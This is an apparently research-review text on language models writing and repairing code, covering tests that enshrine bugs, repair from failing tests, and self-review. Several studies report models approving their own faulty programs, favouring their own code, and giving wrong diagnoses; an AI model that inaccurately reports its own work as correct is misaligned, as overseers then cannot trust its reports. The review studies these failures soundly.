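A model can also write tests after seeing the program. This is common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed methods that use language models to produce the expected results for tests, and found that 75% put the program in the prompt, while 30% included a specification. Tests written after seeing the program may describe what it does, even if nobody intended that behavior.

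*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this effect with 318 faulty methods from 17 Java projects, each with a corrected version. One method should report two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, but the faulty version reports them as unequal if Java stores them as different types of object. Given this code, a model wrote a test that requires "abc" and "abc" to be unequal.

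Eleven models from 2024 and 2025, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, wrote tests for both versions. Zhao and colleagues then ran every test on the faulty and the corrected code:

| Code in the prompt | Tests that require the faulty behaviour | Tests that expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most of the other tests gave the same result on both versions. The models that exposed the most faults when given the corrected code also tended to write the most misleading tests when given the faulty code. Skill at working out what a program does seems to help when the code is correct and hurt when it is faulty.

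The tests improved when the prompt described the method's purpose in words and left out the code. The models wrote these descriptions from the faulty code, with instructions to look for mistakes and not to quote it. Tests based only on a basic version of the descriptions exposed the fault in 4.50% of cases and required the faulty behavior in 2.69%. When the prompt included both the description and the code, the figures were 3.17% and 3.80%, almost as bad as with the code alone. The improvement fits the argument about information, because a model can often infer a method's purpose from its name and surroundings. For example, it can infer from the name `equals` that two identical texts should count as equal.

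Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens when LLM-generated tests become part of a project. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test for each faulty version and could revise it for up to six rounds until it passed. This is also a generate-check-revise loop, but the model revises the test, and the faulty program is the oracle.

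| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only with the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only without the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes either way | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails either way | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tools that generate tests this way normally keep only those that pass on the current code. This would discard all the tests in the second row, which reveal a fault. Between 11% and 29% of the tests kept would fail once the fault was fixed. The faults were artificial, so the rates may differ for real mistakes, but the selection rule would have the same effect.

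Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through later changes to the projects, and between 83% and 91% still required the fault at the end. When a developer corrects the program, the test fails, and an automatic loop that treats existing tests as unchangeable could then put the fault back.

Tests written from the code can preserve an unstated choice even more easily than a bug, because nothing in the requirement contradicts the choice. Suppose a program for the example PRD uses the same projection matrix in all ten runs, and a model writes a test from that code to check that the matrix never changes, which the program passes. If the PRD's author later notices and asks for a new projection in every run, the corrected program will fail the test, even though nobody asked for the matrix to stay the same.

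## Does repair driven by failing tests work?

A generate-check-revise loop is most likely to work when someone other than the model supplies the tests and the tests are right. A failing test then gives the model outside evidence that its program is wrong, and often an example of the correct output.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied this case early on. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Code Llama short exercises from HumanEval and harder problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest questions. The procedure had four steps:

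1. The model writes one or more programs.
2. The experimenters run them on the task's tests and stop if one passes them all.
3. Otherwise, a model reads the failed program and the error message and explains what went wrong.
4. The first model rewrites the program with the help of the explanation.

Any extra attempt is another chance to pass, even if the feedback is useless. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared the pass rate of repair with that of the same number of fresh programs, counting each original and each repair as one program. The gains were modest. GPT-4 beat fresh sampling on APPS by at most 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained only marginally there, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. The gains also depended on how attempts were divided between initial programs and repairs. With ten GPT-4 programs and one repair of each, the pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh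 programs, but it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs with two initial programs and ten repairs of each.

Better explanations of the faults made repair much more effective. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for a weaker one, repair beat fresh sampling at every budget. Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with these explanations, compared with 33.3% with its own. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the participants' in 7 of 80. The participants hadn't written the tasks, so their explanations probably helped because they diagnosed the faults better, rather than because they knew more about what the task's author wanted.

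### Gains by round

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repeated the exercise in April 2026 with seven models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had one attempt and up to four repairs, and saw its previous program and the error message each time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved so far:

| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After two repairs | After four | MBPP, first attempt | After two repairs | After four |
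|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

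Every model improved, and the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Later repairs had fewer failures left to fix, and they also fixed a smaller share of them. In Arimbur's HumanEval counts, summed across all seven models, the first repair fixed 78 of 229 failed programs (34%), the second 21 of 151 (14%), the third 16 of 130 (12%) and the fourth 4 of 114 (4%).

The experimental settings may explain part of this decline. Arimbur set the temperature to zero, so a model given the same prompt should return the same answer. If a repair leaves the program unchanged, the next prompt is identical, and further rounds should produce the same program. Some of the early gains also had little to do with programming skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but its first attempts scored low partly because its reasoning text sometimes prevented Arimbur's software from finding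 the code.

### Why failed assertions are the hardest

The chance of a successful repair depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those that weren't valid Python. They fixed only about 45% of those that failed an assertion, meaning the program ran but returned a wrong result.

When a name is undefined, the error message identifies it and the fix is usually obvious. A failed assertion shows that the result is wrong, but Arimbur points out that the message contains little about what the program computed or why. The model has to find the fault in its own logic. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B failed the assertions for the same problem on all five attempts.

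Undefined names and invalid Python are bugs under any reading of the requirement. But a failed assertion can come from a bug, a missed requirement or a choice that nobody specified, and the error message doesn't show which.

On MBPP, models repaired about 63% of failed assertions, and total gains were larger for every model. Arimbur suggests that MBPP's shorter problems make mistakes easier to diagnose and that lower initial scores leave more room for improvement. Underspecified problems may be another reason. Richter and Papadakis found that some MBPP tests accept only one of several sensible readings of the problem, and Arimbur's models didn't see the tests before their first attempt. If the error message quoted the failed test, it would have shown the model which reading was intended.

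### Repair compared with fresh attempts

Arimbur also compared repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%) did better with repair, and Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% either way. Each difference is at most six problems. The fresh attempts also used a temperature of 0.8, so feedback wasn't the only thing that changed.

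Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) than generating five fresh programs for every problem, but repair stopped as soon as a program passed. Llama 3.3 70B used 231,000 tokens on 820 fresh programs, or about 282 each. If it had also stopped at the first success, and its first attempts had succeeded as often as in the repair experiment, it would have needed at most 276 programs and roughly 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair. The saving therefore seems to come from stopping early, not from the feedback.

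### Is it the failing test or the extra attempt?

Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo because patients may improve without the drug's active ingredient. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, June 2026) applied the same idea to repair. The experiment used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and 290 model-task pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed. For each pair, the model had four more attempts under each of five conditions. A task counted as solved only if a single program passed both the visible tests and a further set that no prompt had quoted.

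| What the model received besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and examples from the tests it failed | 26 |
| The examples alone | 15 |
| Its failed program and general advice (the placebo) | 11 |
| Its failed program alone | 8 |

The placebo had the same layout and number of bullet points as the real examples, but no information about the task. Replacing it with real examples raised the number solved from 11 to 26 (p = 0.004), so the content of a failing test seems to matter. But showing the model its failed program hurt results so much that adding real examples only brought them back to the level of starting afresh. In a separate sample of 60 combinations, the placebo did slightly better than the real examples, so the evidence that content matters is not very stable.

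Chen and colleagues' survey cites İşcan's study for the view that feedback is valuable because a failing test refutes the program. The study's results support this view when feedback is compared with a placebo, but not when repairing a program is compared with asking for a new one, which is the choice a user faces. The two best methods each solved 20 combinations that the other didn't, although two batches of fresh attempts would also have differed somewhat.

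Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, reached a similar conclusion in July with somewhat larger models. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on MBPP tasks with extra tests:

| Percentage of tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
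| Failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |

With test output, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with no retry, but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. Verma found no significant difference between the real test output and the bare notice at any model size, which conflicts with İşcan's main result.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the previous attempt. When a model was shown its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the attempt before, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Larger models copied themselves about as much, but this harmed their results less because their failed programs were closer to correct. Across six combinations of model and numerical precision, the harm shrank steadily as first attempts improved.

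### Stronger models

This trend suggests that repair might overtake fresh sampling in stronger models, and some evidence from 2026 supports that. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent carries out by typing commands. With five independent attempts, the models solved an average of 82.0% of tasks at least once. When each attempt could draw on a summary of the previous one and its test result, they solved 87.1%. Each model improved by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Without the tests, however, revision did worse than choosing among independent attempts.

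Models of the same generation also differ in their ability to use feedback. In a July experiment in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), Claude models had one chance to correct a formal description of a system after seeing every case the description got wrong. Opus and Fable could use this information, Haiku couldn't, and Sonnet's result changed between runs.

In ordinary software work, the tests that would expose a fault are often missing. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, had Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 try to fix 200 reported bugs from SWE-bench. The agents could run the projects' tests and their own scripts, but not the official tests used for scoring. Telling them not to run any tests, and leaving out the software the projects needed, lowered the success rate by 1.25 percentage points on average, which is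 within chance variation. Between 81% and 100% of the failed attempts had passed the agent's own checks. In those cases the agent had no failing test to learn from, so more rounds of testing and repair would probably have changed little.

### When the failing test concerns an open choice

Olausson and colleagues left to later work the question of whether self-repair could resolve ambiguities in a specification. The earlier example with two readings gives part of the answer. In that example, a loop working from the text alone was right at most 70% of the time. If the user adds a test that only the intended reading passes, the limit rises to 100%, because the test supplies the missing information. If both readings pass the test, the limit stays at 70%, however many rounds the loop runs.

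Fresh sampling can also use such a test, by discarding the programs that fail it, but this works only if the model sometimes writes a program that follows the intended reading. If 30% of its programs do, five independent attempts will include at least one in 83% of cases (1 − 0.7⁵). If only 1% do, that falls to 5%. When a model always follows the same wrong reading, repeating the request doesn't help, but a failed test with its expected output could show the model what to change. Repair may therefore have a larger advantage over fresh sampling for open choices than for bugs, but none of these experiments measured the two separately.

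The example PRD asks for ten runs and their average accuracy. Suppose its author wants a new random projection in every run, and the model has written a program that shares one. The author could supply either of these tests:

```python
# Test 1: both readings pass
assert len(result.accuracies) == 10
assert abs(result.average - sum(result.accuracies) / 10) < 1e-9

# Test 2: only a new projection in every run passes
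assert len({R.tobytes() for R in result.starting_projections}) == 10
```

Test 1 can catch the other two kinds of fault. Its first line fails if the program does only five runs, and its second fails if the program divides the sum by nine. The model can repair either fault, and the loop will then stop. But the program will still share one projection, which the test can't detect because both readings produce ten accuracies and a correct average.

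Test 2 counts how many different matrices the runs started with. The program uses only one, so the test fails, and the model can correct the program by moving the line that draws the projection inside the loop. The test also catches a program that redraws the matrix but resets the seed each time. An author who planned to use one particular projection in a product would write 1 instead of 10 in the test and leave the PRD unchanged, so only the test distinguishes the two intentions.

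Whoever writes Test 2 has to know the right answer, notice the choice, and make the program record its starting matrices, which the PRD never mentions. Checking the printed average wouldn't be enough, because a program with a shared projection usually prints a plausible average too.

Official benchmark tests have similar gaps. *TestJack* looks for behaviour that the reference solution has but no official test checks, and writes a new test for it. If the prompt never states the behaviour and most models' programs lack it despite passing the official tests, *TestJack* labels the requirement ambiguous. This label may be wrong, because the models may all have skipped something that was clear.

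Even a well-aimed test can miss errors outside the cases it checks. In İşcan's experiment, programs written with the help of failed examples passed the visible tests on 35 combinations, but they passed the further tests on only 26 of those. A program could satisfy Test 2 by recording ten matrices and training on only the first. It could also use all ten but adjust them during training, although the author wanted them frozen. Both of the author's tests would pass, and the loop would stop without fixing the error.

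## Can a model find its own departures from the requirement?

Many generate-check-revise loops have no failing test to work from, and the only check is a model's opinion of the code. The loop stops too early if the model approves a program that departs from the requirement, and makes unnecessary changes if the model rejects a correct one. Both error rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one that approves everything never raises a false alarm and one that rejects everything never misses a fault.

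Most experiments on self-review use tasks where the requirement determines the correct behaviour. They measure how well models catch bugs and missed requirements, but provide less evidence about how well models notice choices that nobody stated.

### Approving code that behaves differently

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 models modernise old programs and then judge whether the new versions behaved the same. The models in this May 2026 study ranged from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the small Llama 3.1 8B. The programs were 60 functions of at most ten lines in Python 2, which Python 3 has replaced. For 20 of them, an obvious translation can change the result. Division is the main trap:

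```python
def average(a, b):
    return (a + b) / 2

# average(1, 4)    Python 2 -> 2    Python 3 -> 2.5
# average(1, 3)    Python 2 -> 2    Python 3 -> 2.0
```

Python 2 drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, and Python 3 keeps it. Writing `//` instead of `/` restores the old behaviour.

The oracle compared each new program's outputs with Python 2's. Both the value and its type had to match, even inside lists. Python's ordinary comparison treats 2 and 2.0 as equal, but a program that uses 2.0 as a list index will crash. Under the strict comparison, 39.7% of the translations of these 20 functions changed the behaviour. The ordinary comparison would have found only about 26.7%.

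That made 262 changed programs out of 660. In a separate call, Reddy and colleagues gave each model the old code and its own translation, without saying who had written it, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 (31.7%). The average hides a sharp split:

| Model (labels from the study) | Translations that changed behaviour | Share of those the model approved |
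|---|---|---|
| M1 | 41.7% | 100% |
| M4 | 36.7% | 81.8% |
| M2 | 58.3% | 77.1% |
| M8 | 38.3% | 26.1% |
| M6 | 56.7% | 20.6% |
| M7 | 36.7% | 0% |
| M5 | 65.0% | 0% |
| M3, M9, M10, M11 | 15.0% to 48.3% | 0% |

M4 and M7 changed the behaviour equally often, but M4 approved most of its changed programs and M7 approved none. One reason may be that a model can miss the division rule when translating a program but still apply it when reviewing the result. M1, by contrast, correctly described in one review how division differs between the two versions of Python, but then wrongly concluded: "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same."

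The zeros also call for caution. M5 changed the behaviour of 38.3% of the functions that needed no modernising, such as one that adds two numbers. The experiment limited answers to 700 tokens, so some of M5's programs may have been cut short, and a broken program is easy to reject. Reddy and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate, and a model that always answered "no" would also score 0%.

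All 262 cases depart from a stated requirement, which was to keep the behaviour the same. The old code showed what that behaviour was, so the reviewers had all the information they needed, but three of the models still approved most of their own mistakes.

### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, looked for false alarms by showing models only correct programs. In August 2025 they gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the descriptions and reference solutions of more than 700 exercises from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms). The models had to judge whether the code met the requirement. In a second version of the prompt they also had to explain their answer, and in a third they had to correct any program they rejected.

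On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% when it also had to offer a fix. The acceptance rate fell less for the other two models, from 59.1% to 53.0% for Gemini and from 78.0% to 67.0% for Claude. On MBPP, however, Claude accepted more correct programs when it had to explain its verdict (66.1%) than when it didn't (56.9%).

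In March 2026, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, added a faulty version of each program, which makes both kinds of error visible. The results for HumanEval were:

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
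| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

With the longer prompt, all five models accepted less faulty code but also rejected more correct code. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are correct. Based on its rejection rates, GPT-4o would reject about 21 correct programs and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones with the short prompt, so about half of its rejections would be justified. With the long prompt, it would reject about 59 correct programs and all 20 faulty ones. Only a quarter of those rejections would be justified, so a loop that acted on every one would mostly revise code that already worked.

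The exact rates seem to depend on details of the set-up. With the short prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2% in the second.

Jin and Chen suggest that asking for a fix leads models to assume that something is broken. The order of the long prompt is consistent with this, because the model gives its verdict first and explains it only if the verdict is no. Unless the model reasons privately before it answers, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict, so the request itself must have.

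The explanations are also an unreliable guide for repair. When models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations described the symptom correctly in 91% to 100% of cases but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o judged whether the explanations were correct. A loop that passes the explanation to the next revision will often pass on a wrong diagnosis.

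Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model reported a logic error, often without an example that could be checked. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain. A model can make this second mistake when the description leaves a choice open, by treating the option it expects as a requirement.

Some rejections of correct programs may be reasonable, since Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution can reflect just one of several valid readings of the requirement. When asked only for a verdict, all five models rejected correct programs more often on MBPP than on HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of them on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval. One reason may be that MBPP's descriptions are terse and can allow several readings.

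### Listing the obligations before judging

The 2025 study also tried a two-stage prompt that did not ask for a fix. In the first stage, the model reads the requirement and lists what the code has to do, including its inputs and outputs, edge cases and any conditions. In the second, it marks each item as satisfied or not and bases its verdict on the marks. This should make it harder for the model to reject a program for a vague reason.

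| Correct code accepted | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, two stages | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, two stages | QuixBugs, verdict only | QuixBugs, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 72.0% | 63.7% | 48.3% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 82.9% | 56.9% | 66.1% | 80.0% | 77.5% |

Acceptance rose in seven of the nine comparisons, but GPT-4o got much worse on MBPP. One possible reason is that a list of obligations can include invented ones, especially when the description is terse. Another prompt had the model describe the required behaviour and the code's actual behaviour separately before comparing them. GPT-4o did better with this prompt, scoring 85.4%, 68.9% and 90.0% on the three benchmarks.

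All the programs in this experiment were correct, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The improvement could therefore reflect better judgement or just greater leniency.

Jin and Chen (2026) reduce false rejections by running the code. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on some extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes, and the fix either fails or behaves identically, the filter overrules the rejection. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. However, the filter gets much of its information from the benchmark's tests, so this is no longer self-review.

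### Does a fresh session help?

A model that reviews its code in the same conversation where it wrote it can see all its earlier reasoning, which may make the code look right. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewing in a new conversation removes this bias. The March 2026 study, since revised, used Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 texts with five planted errors each: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. For example, a function that counted Korean business days treated Saturday as a working day.

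The model reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions. The scores are F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were right. Cohen's *d* is the average lead of the fresh, text-only review in the first run, divided by the standard deviation of that lead across texts. A value of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

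| Review condition | F1, all runs | Lead of the fresh, text-only review in run 1 (*d*) | Adjusted p-value, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 28.6% | | |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 23.8% | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 0.72 | 0.004 |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh, text-only review beat all the others, but it had tested only the first run. Song later discovered that most of the findings in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that saved the results. Song excluded that run, after which only the advantage over a second review in the same session remained significant.

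Even that advantage may not come from the fresh session alone, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English. The scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. Performance was also poor throughout. The fresh, text-only reviewer found 27.1% of the planted errors, and 31.5% of its reports were correct. On code, its F1 score was 40.7%, compared with 37.0% for a single review in the original session.

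The design has a more basic limit for a loop that checks code against a PRD, because the text-only reviewer never saw the original request. It could notice that a business-day function counts Saturdays, but not that the function lacks a feature the user asked for. Reviewers that saw the request scored no better, but all the planted errors were faults in the text, and none was an unstated choice.

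Reddy and colleagues' results also suggest that a fresh session isn't enough. Their models judged the translations in a separate call, without knowing whose code it was, and M1 still approved all 25 of its changed programs.

### Twenty requests in a row

The most recent evidence comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026). Its benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

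The ten agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but on average only 51% of their chains ended with every test passing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 66.7%. After an agent left a mistake behind, later requests failed more often, and the agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the failed tests.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run barely predicted whether the submission was correct. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

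Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a separate review would catch the mistakes. They collected 109 faulty implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 programs. They didn't know who had written them, and they could write and run tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Half of the reviewers' results are enough to show the pattern:

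| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

A simple measure of skill is

*J* = (share of faulty code rejected) + (share of correct code accepted) − 1,

which is 0 for a reviewer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Opus 5.5 had the highest value, 0.230 + 0.922 − 1 ≈ 0.15. GPT-6 Astra rejected far more faulty code, but it rejected correct code almost as readily, and its *J* was 0.01.

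These models are much stronger than the ones Jin and Chen tested, yet most of them accepted far more faulty code. The faults were probably harder to see. Jin and Chen used known bugs in short exercises, while an agent had missed these faults and considered its work finished.

Several models were also more lenient with their own code, although nobody told them it was theirs. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty programs and 75% of other models'. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of the others'. They also rejected less of their own correct code. This is plausibly because a model tends to understand a request the same way when it reviews as when it writes, so if it misread the request the first time, the faulty program matches its misreading. The same tendency would make self-review a poor way to notice a choice the request left open, since the code already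 contains the option the reviewer expects.

### How much does an outside "that's wrong" add?

In a further experiment, the agents received a short message after a mistake, saying that outside verification had failed and that they should fix the code, but not what was wrong. With one attempt, they fixed between 29.4% (Kimi K3) and 45.4% (GPT-6 Astra) of their mistakes.

Cuadron and Gupta compared this with a fresh start, in which the agent began the next request in a new conversation, on the same broken code and without the message. They measured how often the next request failed its own tests:

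| | No message, same conversation | Change with a fresh start | Change with the message and one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | +4.1 points | −6.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | +0.4 points | −6.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.4% | −1.2 points | −5.7 points |

A fresh start made no clear difference for two of the models and made Fable 5 slightly worse. The message helped all three. When agents received it after every failed request except the last, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for GPT-5.6 to 22.1 for GLM-5.3. The repairs also caused damage, raising the share of chains in which working behaviour broke at some point by 3.2 to 8.9 points.

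Per message, specific information helped more than repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 repaired 30.0% of its mistakes after one bare message and 53.9% after up to eight. It repaired 46.4% after a single message that named the failing tests, about as many as after three or four bare messages.

False alarms from outside the model did limited harm. When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were told that correct work had failed, in the same conversation where they had done it, they broke it in only 1.4% and 1.7% of cases. But in fresh conversations, when one correct submission in ten drew a false alarm, the five agents with complete results broke between 3.5% and 11.4% of the work they had been told to fix.

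A stated requirement can also become an unstated one when the model loses the conversation. In one chain, the eighth request was for three decorators, which are markers attached to a function, and it specified what two of them do when used alone. The ninth was for all three to work together and didn't mention single use. GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It rewrote them and broke the behaviour specified in the eighth request. The test for the ninth request passed, so a reviewer who knew only that request would have had no reason to object. Broken behaviour of this kind accounted for 44% of the first failures in a chain, and in most of these cases the agent broke something added for an earlier request.

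BOBA mainly concerns stated requirements, because three models had to agree that each specification covered the behaviour checked by its hidden tests. But when an AI judge re-examined the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to a test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. In many of those cases, the agent may simply have chosen a different option from the project's developers.

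For such a choice, the outside message supplies information missing from the text. If the agent knows which choice is in question and there are only two options, "that's wrong" identifies the right one. But the agent first has to find the choice, which the model in Mitsui's experiment rarely did when it reviewed finished programs. The repair rates in BOBA combine these cases with ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how often the message led an agent to the option the developers had in mind.

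## Does it help to fix a written specification first and revise against it?

A model that reviews code against a short request has to work out each time what the request requires, and it can reach different answers in different rounds. A detailed written specification gives every round the same target. Some developers use one in a loop with two stages. First, a model reviews and revises the specification until a review finds nothing to correct. The developer then freezes the text, and the model revises only the code:

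```python
spec = write_spec(requirement)
while problems := review(spec, existing_code):     # stage 1
    spec = revise(spec, problems)

frozen_spec = spec
code = write_code(frozen_spec)
clean_rounds = 0
while clean_rounds < 2:                            # stage 2
    problems = review(code, frozen_spec)
    if problems:
        code = revise(code, problems)
        clean_rounds = 0
    else:
        clean_rounds += 1
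```

The original requirement appears only in the first line. If the first draft of the specification misstates it, later rounds will correct the error only when the error also conflicts with the existing code.

### Thirty-one rounds of review

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, used this procedure to change a 717,725-line coding assistant that runs inside the editor VS Code. Closing the assistant's panel used to stop the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the reopened panel to show the same live output without gaps or repeats. No existing test covered this behaviour because the program had never had it.

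The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a specification and compared it with the existing code in 14 separate sessions, making about 85 corrections. The number of files the specification covered grew from 110 to 160 because the agent kept finding parts of the program it had overlooked. It then wrote the code in under two and a half hours and fixed the errors that the compiler and unit tests reported. In 17 further sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections.

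| Round | Corrections to the specification | Corrections to the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≈5 | 10 |
| 2 | ≈5 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 21 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 7 | ≈5 | 8 |
| 8 | ≈5 | 13 |
| 9 | ≈5 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 3 |
| 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 15 | | 10 |
| 16 | | 0 |
| 17 | | 0 |

(Abenhaïm lost some of the records and entered an estimate of five for those rounds.)

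The work took three days and cost $2,430. Nobody read the code, and nobody tried the finished program until after the last round. It behaved as specified on the first try. The project's older unit tests still passed, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty more sessions.

The number of corrections didn't fall steadily in either stage. Four of the last five specification rounds produced more corrections than any of the first five. On the code side, stopping as soon as a round found only two problems would have ended the process after round 5, with 62 of the 116 corrections still to come. The counts don't show whether later rounds noticed old faults that earlier ones had missed or whether the corrections introduced new ones.

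The sudden drop to zero also makes the end of the loop hard to interpret. If each round has a chance *q* of finding a particular fault, the chance that two rounds both miss it is (1 − *q*)². In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty programs. At those rates, two rounds would both miss a single remaining fault 46% to 67% of the time, but would miss all of ten separate faults less than 2% of the time. A detailed specification may make faults easier to find, but the same model may overlook the same fault in every round, and then extra rounds add little.

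Thirty sessions without a bug are moderate evidence too. By the earlier formula for repeated samples, they are compatible with a fault that appears in up to one session in ten.

This is a single case, and Abenhaïm, who judged the result, also wrote the program and runs the company that distributes the agent. Nobody attempted the same change without the specification rounds, so the success could be due mainly to the model, the 17 code reviews or the agent's 250,000-character standing instructions. No person reviewed the code, so nobody checked how many of the 116 corrections fixed real faults.

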